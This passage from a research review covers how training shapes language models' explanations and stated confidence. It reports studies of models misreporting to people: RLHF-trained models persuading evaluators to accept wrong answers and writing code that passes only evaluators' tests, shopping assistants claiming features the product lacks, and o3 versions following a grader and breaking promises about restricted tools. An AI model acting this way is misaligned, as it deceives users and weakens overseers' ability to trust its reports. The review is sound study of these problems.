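Classification on new data still improved slightly. With guided top-layer attention, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, out of 100) rose from 91.0 to 93.1 on Movies, a set of longer film reviews, and from 94.4 to 95.1 on Yelp reviews. Much of the gain came from fewer runs doing badly. The penalty helped somehow, but probably not by making the model rely more on the marked words, since there is little sign that reliance changed.

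The penalties on rollout and input-times-gradient barely moved even their own scores. Both techniques depend on the whole network, so lowering the penalty means changing computations in many layers. Ferreira and colleagues had also chosen the training settings for good classification, which favors leaving the explanation loss high. They therefore tried a constrained version:

minimize L_cls(θ) subject to L_expl(θ) ≤ b

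They set the bound b close to the lowest explanation loss the network reached when trained on that loss alone, so training can no longer improve classification by leaving the explanation loss high.

| Constrained training | DecompX with classification head | F1 on SST-2 test | F1 on Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales (for comparison) | 58.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 |
| Bound on top-layer attention | 57.6 | 94.5 | 90.6 |
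| Bound on rollout | 76.9 | 91.1 | 89.6 |
| Bound on input-times-gradient | 61.3 | 91.6 | 75.8 |

With rollout as the guide, the non-guided attributions did change, which suggests that the classifier now relied more on the marked words. This also makes the earlier result more convincing, because if DecompX can detect a change in reliance, its flat score under the ordinary penalty probably wasn't a measurement failure.

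Classification got worse in both cases where the constraint changed the rest of the network. The largest drop, to 75.8 on Movies, is a poor estimate of how much relying on human reasons hurts classification, because the score had a standard deviation of 15.1 across seeds and DecompX had moved by less than 3 points. Rollout guidance changed reliance much more and lowered the Movies score by 1.4 points. The safer conclusion is that making attributions more like human ones didn't improve performance. Across individual models, agreement with rationales also didn't predict F1 on new data.

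This evidence comes from one task and one pretrained network. Non-guided attributions are also only estimates of what a model relies on. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of altering the input. It criticizes gradient techniques because sensitivity to tiny changes doesn't predict the effect of larger ones. Agreement among several non-guided techniques is better evidence than the result of any one of them.

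### Whether the gains depend on human marks

If guidance improves accuracy without much changing what the model relies on, the improvement may not come from the human marks. *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested this on models that answer questions about pictures. Its main dataset, VQA-CPv2, gives each type of question a different mix of answers in training and testing. A model that has learned to answer "two" to most "how many" questions will do badly if "two" is rare in the test.

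Two methods, HINT and SCR, had raised accuracy on this dataset by 8 to 10 points. Both train the model to make its answers more sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with random cues and with irrelevant ones, which they made by subtracting each region's human importance score from 1.

| Cues used in training | Accuracy with HINT | Accuracy with SCR |
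|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The human cues contributed nothing measurable to accuracy. Models trained with human, irrelevant and random cues also got mostly the same questions right and wrong. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to regularization, because all the cues made the models fit their training data less closely. With human cues, HINT's training accuracy fell from 84.0 to 73.9. Its test accuracy also fell, from 64.4 to 61.3, on VQAv2, where the mix of answers is similar in the training and test data. A model trained without cues, using a cruder penalty that pushed the scores of all possible answers towards zero on 1% of the training data, reached an accuracy of 48.9 on VQA-CPv2.

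Models given human cues were better than the others at finding relevant regions, but the region that most influenced a correct answer was among the three most relevant only 30% of the time with HINT and 20% with SCR.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) argues that such tests are unfair to human cues. For many of the questions, the image features given to the model lack the relevant object, so proper grounding is impossible. The cues are also often wrong. In GQA, another picture-question dataset, matching objects to cues by position produced 5.4 "relevant" objects per question, while matching by meaning produced 2.6. Such poor cues could hide a real advantage over random ones, but they wouldn't explain why random cues add 8 points. The regularization effect therefore stands, and any paper that credits human rationales still needs to compare them with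 meaningless ones.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, responded by changing what the training asks for. They kept the penalty for attributions that differ from people's and added three requirements on the model's answers:

- It should answer correctly when it receives only the important parts of the image.
- It should be as uncertain as possible when the important parts are missing.
- Its answer should stay the same when unimportant parts change.

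A model can't meet these three requirements by rearranging its attributions, because they test how its output responds to evidence. Ying and colleagues report better accuracy both on familiar data and on data with a different mix of answers. These gains are harder to attribute to the effect Shrestha and colleagues found, which helped only when the mix changed. The second requirement also trains the model's uncertainty directly by tying it to missing evidence, though people still decide which evidence counts.

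Results for text classifiers remain uneven. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) applied a penalty on last-layer attention to four small language models on 14 versions of six datasets, with three training runs for each combination. Average performance rose in 27 of the 56 combinations, but by their bootstrap test the improvement was consistent in only 10 of those, five of them with BERT. The best result was on recognizing arguments about unfamiliar topics, where BERT's F1 score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics. None of the other three models improved on the unfamiliar topics.

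Kamp and colleagues also tried to predict when rationales would help. They measured how much a model's confidence in the correct label changed when it was given only the marked words. They expected rationales that suffice for the answer to be the most useful in training, but found no such relationship. If anything, models were more often right on texts where the unmarked words contributed a lot. The words people leave out of a rationale can matter to a model, so a penalty that treats them as irrelevant may remove useful information.

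### Studies that report gains in faithfulness

Some papers report that training made explanations more faithful as well as more plausible. Most rely on two deletion tests. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls without the highlighted words, and sufficiency measures how far it falls with only those words. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, on the usual scale, low sufficiency. What these results show depends on whether the tests were also used in training.

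In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) trained a classifier together with an extractor that picks out important words. The extractor learned from human rationales, and the training loss included both deletion tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. On e-SNLI, a set of sentence pairs with human highlights, agreement with the human marks (a token-level F1 score) rose from 0.25 to 0.79. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.24 to 0.33 and sufficiency improved from 0.21 to 0.06, while accuracy stayed at about 90%. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini scored the extractor's own highlights, so all of these gains are in properties that the training targeted.

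This is still better evidence than a rise in guided attention, because deleting words tests behavior. The classifier can only do well if its output depends on those words, at least in shortened texts. By the standard of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, training on the altered texts is even an advantage, because a model's response to inputs it has never encountered is weak evidence of how it handles normal ones. But the classifier could have learned to handle shortened texts differently from whole ones, and only a measure not used in training could rule that out.

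REFER's results on wrong predictions are the most relevant to confidence. When the classifier was wrong, its highlights still matched human marks fairly well, with an F1 of 0.70 compared with 0.80 when it was right. But when only the highlighted words were kept, its confidence fell by 0.16 on wrong predictions and 0.05 on right ones, so the highlights for wrong predictions were still plausible but explained those predictions less well.

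REGEX, a method from Li, He and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, uses no human rationales, though papers sometimes group it with REFER. Its robustness training makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input. It also trains the classifier's attention to match a different attribution computed from the same classifier. Deletion scores improved for most combinations of dataset and attribution technique, including techniques the training didn't use. For DeepLift on film reviews, comprehensiveness rose from 0.25 to 0.52, and that gain disappeared entirely without the robustness training. The only evidence on plausibility is a pair of example reviews whose highlights look sensible. These results suggest that developers can improve faithfulness without human rationales, but they have little bearing on whether training for plausibility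 makes explanations faithful.

Two studies of hate speech detection allow a more direct comparison. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained a single set of attention weights in BERT to match human rationales. The overlap score between the model's highlights and people's was 0.539, against 0.130 for ordinary BERT. Sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013, but comprehensiveness, which measures how much deleting the highlighted words affects the model's predictions, was slightly lower, at 0.417 against 0.447. In Portuguese, deleting the highlighted words had about half the effect of deleting the words that two standard attribution techniques picked for ordinary versions of the same base model.

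In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) added a separate output to a classifier and trained that output to predict which words people would mark. They didn't train the classifier's attributions directly, but agreement with human rationales still rose slightly, from 0.55 to 0.58 under integrated gradients and from 0.47 to 0.50 under SHAP. Learning to predict human marks may have changed what the classifier relied on. But agreement also rose, to 0.56 and 0.49, in a version trained to ignore demographic information without using rationales, so part of the gain may have nothing to do with human marks. Talukdar and colleagues warn against reading higher plausibility as faithfulness.

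### Plausibility as a training goal

Some researchers think developers shouldn't train for plausibility even if it does no measurable harm. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), also by Jacovi and Goldberg, notes that people explain things for different purposes, such as teaching, checking someone's understanding, assigning blame or persuading. A person who asks why an AI system made a decision wants to understand it, not to be talked into accepting it. Training for plausibility makes persuasion the system's goal, which conflicts most with the user's interest when the decision is wrong. The paper compares the result to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie, and concludes that pursuing plausibility "is an ethical issue".

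Its main illustration is a made-up film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A selector picks some words from the review, and a predictor classifies the review from those words alone. Developers have trained the selector to copy human rationales. Suppose the system wrongly labels this review negative because it associates "Iran" with negative reviews, so that replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label. People rarely give "Iran" as a reason, so the selector gives the predictor only "disappointed", and the predictor labels the review negative.

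This explanation is faithful by the usual definition, because the predictor received only the word "disappointed". But the selector had already determined the outcome on other grounds. A user would think the system had misread one word, when it was actually biased about a country. Training on human rationales led the selector to pass the acceptable word to the predictor.

Jacovi and Goldberg found signs that selectors can pass on decisions in this way. They gave a separate classifier only the positions of the highlighted words in IMDB film reviews, without the words themselves. For one system, the classifier predicted the decision 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The highlights therefore carried information that no reader would look for there, though this doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions. Jacovi and Goldberg propose that the system first decide on the full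 text, then choose words that lead to the same decision on their own, and present those words only as supporting evidence. The user can then judge how good that evidence is.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models. A plausible rationale is evidence that a model can write rationales, which is useful, but it is not evidence that the rationale explains the model's decision. The paper notes that people have the same weakness. In some experiments, people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly altered.

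*Learning to Explain* (2026) trains a program to predict human rationales from a model's attention patterns. It defends plausibility as a more principled standard than faithfulness when an explanation has to make sense to people. It argues that faithfulness tests are flawed because deleting words creates unnatural text, a network may compensate for the missing words in other ways, and nobody has the true explanation to compare with. These are real problems, but agreement with people still doesn't measure what the model did. If a classifier relies on "film", a program trained on human rationales will probably still highlight "wonderful".

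A more moderate reply is that the two aims are compatible. Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, compared six attribution techniques on three text classification tasks, using GPT-4 in place of a human expert to rank the important words. They had checked GPT-4's rankings against one researcher's. Two of the techniques, Shapley values and LIME, did best on deletion tests and also had over 60% overlap with GPT-4's top four words on two datasets. But these texts averaged only seven to nine words, so two random choices of four words would overlap by about half, and the full rankings were only weakly correlated.

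GPT-4's rankings did better on the deletion tests than the gradient techniques on at least one dataset, although GPT-4 had no access to the classifier's workings. Apparently, an explanation written from the text alone can score well if the classifier relies on the words that anyone would pick. So Lu and Ma are right that a plausible explanation can also be faithful, and there is no reason to prefer an explanation that people find strange. But they didn't train any model towards human explanations, and their result depends on people and the classifier already using similar evidence. When the two use different evidence, as in the review about Iran, training for plausibility rewards the wrong explanation.

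It can also hide a problem in the data. Before training, the attention on "film" in the invented review would have alerted a developer to it. If the penalty moves that attention to "wonderful" while the classifier still uses "film", the problem remains but is harder to find.

### What carries over to confidence

A model trained to state the confidence that people would have may match people's confidence on new questions, just as guided attention may match human rationales on new reviews. Such a match means that the model has learned to produce the report, because the training penalty applies to the report. To find out whether the model's underlying uncertainty also changed, the developer needs a measure that the training didn't act on, such as how much the model's sampled answers disagree. The shuffled-target control is the counterpart of the experiments with random cues. In this control,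 a comparison model trains on the same confidence values assigned to the wrong questions. If the comparison model improves as much as the original, the benefit didn't come from learning which questions people find hard.

The analogy is weak in several places. Explanation regularization is supposed to change how a classifier decides, so an unchanged DecompX score counts as a failure. Confidence training may not have that aim, since a developer might be happy with exactly the same answers as long as the model indicated more accurately which ones are guesses. Unchanged output consistency would then be fine, and the test would be whether stated confidence tracks that consistency more closely from question to question.

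Attributions and stated confidence are also produced differently. A program computes an attribution from the network's internal values by a fixed formula, so changing the attribution means changing something inside the network, even if only in the top layer. A model's stated confidence and the reasons it writes for its answers are generated text, and no formula derives them from the computation behind the answer. Training might therefore disconnect them from that computation even more easily than it can disconnect an attribution. The experiments in this section can't settle this because they used small classifiers that don't state their confidence in words.

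A model's confidence can be checked against whether its answers turn out right, but a correct answer doesn't show that the explanation given for it was true.

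## Training confidence on what people believe or approve

Most of the human judgments used to train chatbots are simpler than soft labels or rationales. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers rarely ask raters about confidence, but raters judge tone along with content, so their choices affect how sure the finished model sounds. Raters who can't check which answer is correct may pick the more convincing one.

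### How raters' choices reach stated confidence

Developers usually turn these choices into training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a reward model, a second network that scores answers, to predict which answer raters will choose. Then they train the language model to write answers that score well. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual loss for the reward model as

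L = −E[log σ(R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r))]

Here x is the prompt, y_c is the answer the rater chose, y_r is the one the rater rejected, and R is the score. The function σ converts the difference between the two scores into a probability. The loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Correctness doesn't appear in the formula, so it matters only as far as raters can recognize it.

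Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose raters see many pairs of answers that differ only in whether they begin with "I think", and choose the version without it 60% of the time. The reward model's loss is lowest when it scores that version ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 higher, so it learns a small bonus for leaving out the hedge.

Developers usually also penalize the language model for moving away from its starting behavior. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy multiplies the odds of the plain version by exp(0.41/β), which is about 58 when β = 0.1. A model that used to hedge half its answers would hedge fewer than 2% of them, and it would lose hedges on wrong answers too. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model, has the same optimum.

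### The penalty for hedging

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of such a penalty in models available in 2023. They compared three related OpenAI models from different stages of training. The base model and the one trained on example instructions used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the one trained with RLHF used more expressions of certainty than hedges.

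They also had a public reward model score answers to questions about capital cities, with the answers worded in 30 common ways. Plain wording ("It's...") scored 4.03 on average, emphatic wording ("I'm certain it's...") scored 0.82, and hedged wording scored −1.86. The human choices behind that reward model showed a similar but much weaker pattern. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%).

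Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt, not in favor of certainty. Either bias would have much the same effect on readers, because people in their experiments took plain answers as confident ones. The counts of human choices are weak evidence by themselves, since some hedged answers may have lost because they were worse. The capital-city test is more convincing because only the wording varied.

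Leng and colleagues found a similar bias when confidence was stated as a number. They took pairs of answers that raters had compared and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two copies of the same answer differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favored the copy with high confidence, even if raters had rejected the answer. Language models trained with RLHF or DPO also gave mostly high confidence scores, while the same models gave a wider range of scores before that training.

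Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to favor high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

r = r̂ + w(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

In this formula, r̂ is the score for the answer without its confidence statement, Δ is a running average of these scores, s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and w is 2. If the average is 1 and an answer scores 2, a stated confidence of 0.9 raises the reward to 2.8 and a stated confidence of 0.1 lowers it to 1.2. If the answer scores 0, the reward is −0.8 at a stated confidence of 0.9 and 0.8 at 0.1.

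Both remedies reduced calibration error and improved discrimination, with accuracy similar to or better than under ordinary RLHF. But they tie confidence to what the reward model or the raters approve of, not to known correct answers, so they help only if approval is a good guide to correctness. The adjusted reward is also linear in the stated confidence s, so stating 0 or 1 always maximizes the expected reward, even for an answer with a 70% chance of being good.

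Newer reward models still penalize hedging. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the one Zhou and colleagues had used and one that led a standard ranking. All five favored a wrong answer stated directly over the same wrong answer beginning "I'm not entirely sure". When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

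Fein and colleagues partly removed the reward models' bias against hedged answers. They averaged a model's internal activations over hedged answers and over direct ones, took the difference as a "hedging" direction, and subtracted the component along that direction from each answer's activations. The corrected models favored direct answers on questions where they had ranked the options correctly, and hedged answers where they had ranked them wrongly. So the reward models contained some information about their own reliability, which the bias had hidden. The same method didn't work well on sycophancy, the tendency to favor answers that agree with the user's beliefs.

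Raters' dislike of hedges probably doesn't fully explain overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes part of it to the conversational format, because instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) leaves open how much RLHF contributes to the internal mechanism behind inflated confidence, because measuring this would require comparing models from each stage of training.

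Preference training may also change how uncertain the model is. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a proposed cause, "preference collapse", in which training concentrates probability on one answer and neglects alternatives that could be correct. Suppose a model gave one answer 60% of the time before training and gives it 95% of the time afterward. "I'm sure" would then be faithful, although the answer is no more likely to be right.

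### Approval without correctness

A model can also win approval by arguing better for a wrong answer. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

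For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
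|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. On the question task, evaluators also marked more wrong answers as right with 100% confidence. The models had learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue more consistently. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

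Wen and colleagues then trained models on correctness, using the right answers and the full set of programming tests. Correctness rose, approval rose slightly or fell, and the models misled evaluators far less. On programming, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated. On the question task, the explanations were often unconvincing and left evaluators unsure, because the models weren't rewarded for explaining themselves well.

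The question-answering results now look much weaker. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that training had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model never received the passage at all. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't identify correct answers, so the model could improve its score only by learning to persuade. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

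The researchers then gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, switched to a newer model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They tested only the reward model based on general preferences and didn't repeat the human study.

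Wen and colleagues defend their design in the forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The second point is reasonable, since the reward model should share its raters' limits, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the answering model. Their experiment shows what can happen when a model can't improve by being right, but it is weak evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. The programming result is less affected. Training cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if this and the limit on program length explained most of the effect.

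*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence of the underlying problem. It studies shopping assistants trained for users' immediate satisfaction. A user wants a certain feature, and the assistant has information that the cheapest product has it, information that the product lacks it, or no information either way. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Assistant's information | Claimed the feature: before → after training | Expressed uncertainty: before → after training |
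|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% |
| No information | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% |

The assistant usually admitted that it didn't know before training, but rarely did afterwards. Liang and colleagues estimated the model's belief from its probabilities on a multiple-choice version of the question. The increase in claims was largest where that belief gave them little support. They conclude that the model still tracked the truth but had stopped reporting it, which would make its confidence unfaithful as well as wrong.

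Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' satisfaction can produce this behavior. They have doubts about RLHF with paid annotators, who may check answers more carefully than a shopper would. The risk therefore depends on how much of an answer the people approving it can verify.

### Rewarding acceptance only when the answer is right

People's reactions can still be useful in training if the reward also depends on correctness. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a speaker model to make a listener accept its right answers and reject its wrong ones. The speaker answered each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times, and a second language model, acting as the listener, judged whether to accept each response. To make the listener judge by the wording rather than by its own knowledge, the researchers told it to ignore what it knew and replaced the answer in each response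 with a placeholder.

A response counted as accepted if the listener's probability of accepting it was above the training-data median. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then compared the responses to each question and trained the speaker with DPO to favor the better ones. The table compares their ranking with one based only on approval.

| Answer | Listener's decision | LACIE | Approval alone |
|---|---|---|---|
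| Correct | Accept | Best | Best |
| Wrong | Reject | Best | Worst |
| Correct | Reject | In between | Worst |
| Wrong | Accept | Worst | Best |

LACIE ranks a wrong answer that the listener rejects as highly as a correct one that the listener accepts. The speaker gains nothing from being right in that comparison, so the training mainly changes how the speaker presents what it knows. LACIE also treats accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a correct one.

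Suppose a speaker scores 1 when the listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one, 0.5 when the listener rejects a right answer, and 0 when the listener accepts a wrong one. These values are invented, since LACIE only ranks the outcomes. If the answer has probability p of being right, the speaker scores p on average by convincing the listener and 0.5p + (1 − p) by not convincing them. Convincing the listener is therefore better only when p is above two thirds, whereas a speaker rewarded only for approval does better by convincing the listener at every value of p.

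In tests with the simulated listener, training with listener feedback raised the AUROC of the listener's acceptance from 0.54 to 0.74 for the base version of Mistral-7B. Training only to prefer correct answers raised it to 0.58, so better presentation needed some feedback about the listener, at least in this comparison. The model trained with listener feedback also declined to answer about 25% of the questions, up from less than 1%, although no training example contained a refusal. These were mostly questions that the original model tended to get wrong.

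Five human annotators responded in much the same way when they judged answers from Mistral-7B before and after training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues excluded questions whose answers the annotators already knew. The last row of the table was calculated by subtraction from the reported counts.

| | Before training (79 answers) | After training (78 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 31 | 30 |
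| Correct, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong, rejected | 10 | 24 |

The model gave 37 correct answers both before and after LACIE training, but people became better at spotting its errors, accepting 41% of the wrong answers afterwards compared with 76% before. Overall acceptance fell from 80% to 60%, so a developer who measured only approval would have concluded that LACIE had made the model worse. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, correctness also stayed about the same, but approval rose and people became worse at spotting errors.

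The human test is small and covers one model on trivia questions with known answers. LACIE also needs known answers for training, so it doesn't directly help with questions nobody can check.

LACIE also does not require the reasons a model gives to be true. Before training, the speaker model often invented backstories, such as a memory of seeing a film in a theater. LACIE ranks a correct answer accepted because of such a story as highly as one accepted for honest reasons. After training, the model gave more details and sometimes took an irritatingly superior tone ("Pearl Harbor. Duh."). Its confidence may be a better guide to its errors while its explanation for that confidence is still made up.

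### How confident wording sounds

LACIE uses a listener model to judge how confident a response sounds. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) used human ratings instead in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. They had four language models write answers at five levels of confidence, from firm statements to refusals, and sampled 10,000 of the answers. Five people rated how confident each answer sounded, from 0 to 100. The researchers then trained a small model, which they call a mapper, to predict these ratings from the text.

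The mapper's mean squared error was 51, a typical error of about 7 points on the 100-point scale. GPT-5, prompted to rate the same sentences, had a mean squared error of 183, or about 14 points. The comparison favors the mapper, which had trained on human ratings from the same project.

The ratings also make people look more consistent than they are, because Tao and colleagues kept only the 12,762 of 50,000 that fell within one standard deviation of the average their most reliable annotators gave for each level. They acknowledge that a reader could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean either 30% or 70%. A model whose wording fits the average reader can still mislead many individual readers.

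The mapper scores only how confident a sentence sounds, so "It's probably 1987" gets the same score whether the year is right or wrong. To test whether the confidence was deserved, Tao and colleagues separately compared the mapper's scores with the correctness of models' answers on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. With ordinary prompts, GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.50, meaning that how confident it sounded did not help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4 did somewhat better, at 0.62.

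Telling the models to hedge when unsure raised Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC to 0.82 and cut its calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20. GPT-5 hardly improved, with an AUROC of only 0.53. Both models can write fluent hedges, so the difference is in where they put them.

Human ratings can therefore guide how a hedge is worded, but not where it is placed. When Tao and colleagues later fine-tuned a model, they placed hedges based on the model's own consistency. If raters' approval also decides the placement, their dislike of hedges affects both wording and placement.

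### Models that follow the grader

Even a reward that favors well-placed doubt can teach a model to express doubt because it expects a grader to reward it, rather than because the doubt is useful to the reader. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that the two reasons are indistinguishable while the grader rewards the right behavior.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards a certain coding style and a developer that wants the opposite style. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure is the "grader gap":

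gap = rate(grader wants the style, developer doesn't) − rate(developer wants the style, grader doesn't)

Each rate is how often that copy uses the style. If the copies used it 80% and 30% of the time, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities, such as users and developers, stayed comparatively small. They checked the measure on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had deliberately trained to exploit its rewards. On one coding style, that model's gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

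They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish without the tool. Whether the late version of o3 kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. The early version's behavior changed much less.

None of these tests measured stated confidence, and the run aimed to improve capabilities, not to win human approval. The result is not evidence that raters' preferences cause this behavior, and rewards for correct answers could cause it too. Still, a model that hedges because it expects a grader to reward hedging could score well on a calibration test but stop hedging where it expects no such reward. To detect this, a developer could give two copies of the model opposite beliefs about whether the grader rewards hedging, ask both the same questions, and compare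 their stated confidence.

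## Where a language model's stated confidence comes from

A language model with no special training in stating its confidence may still write "80%" when asked how sure it is of an answer. It produces that number by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and choosing one. The 80 could reflect an evaluation of the answer, or the probabilities the model gave to the answer's words. It could also be the kind of number that usually follows such a request in the training data. Raters' approval and other training signals modify whichever of these processes already produces the number, so their effect depends on which one it is.

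Researchers study this process through a model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. They use three main tools:

- A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that predicts something, such as whether the answer is right.
- Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another to find out which ones change the output.
- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations, such as the average difference between confident and doubtful answers, and measures how the output shifts.

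A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Patching and steering can show that the model uses it.

### An evaluation stored after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model evaluates its answer only when asked for its confidence, or does so automatically and stores the result. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on trivia questions. They showed the model each question with its earlier answer, then asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" (0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0), without writing out any reasoning. The model had answered 77% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71.

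The experiments depend on the order of the text. For example, a prompt might contain a question about the name for a hare's nest, the model's answer ("form"), a line break, the confidence instructions, and "Confidence:", in that order. A language model processes each token using only the text before it. At the line break, it has processed the question and answer but not the request for confidence, so any evaluation of the answer stored there must have formed without that request. Although the model is processing an answer it has already written, it would compute the same activations while writing it, given the same preceding text.

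Steering at the line break raised or lowered the model's stated confidence, and worked best in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon, just before the model states its confidence, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token right after the line break or at the colon just before the answer.

In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with averages. The model could no longer evaluate the answer, and its confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in layer 25 alone, recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring those of the next token recovered none.

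The activations at the line break might have stored the answer itself and not an evaluation of it. To check, Kumaran and colleagues swapped these activations between questions. Replacing the activations from a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence one lowered the model's stated confidence, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between two high-confidence answers, or two low-confidence ones, had less effect.

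They then used a shorter prompt, which asked for a digit from 0 to 9, and traced the information's route by preventing some positions from reading others. Preventing the final colon from reading the question and answer changed about 10% of the digits, no more than a control did. Preventing it from reading the line break changed about 21%, with the largest effect in layers 30 to 36. Preventing the line break from reading the answer changed about 20%, in layers 22 to 28. So the information seems to move from the answer to the line break and then, in later layers, to the colon.

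The line break carries much of the information behind the confidence reports, but not all of it. With the original, longer prompt, preventing all later tokens from reading the end of the answer changed 50% of the reports. When only the line break could read it, 20% changed. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and on other questions. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, patching and swapping still worked at the line break, but erasing the activations there made no difference, apparently because the written reasoning contained the same information.

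The stored evaluation contains information beyond the probabilities the model gave to its answer. Six measures of those probabilities, such as their mean and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's stated confidence, and the line break's activations explained another 38%. A faithfulness test based only on output probabilities would therefore score Gemma's reports poorly, even though they depend on something the model computed about its answer. But a richer evaluation isn't necessarily more accurate. The mean log-probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 versus 0.71).

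### What the report leaves out

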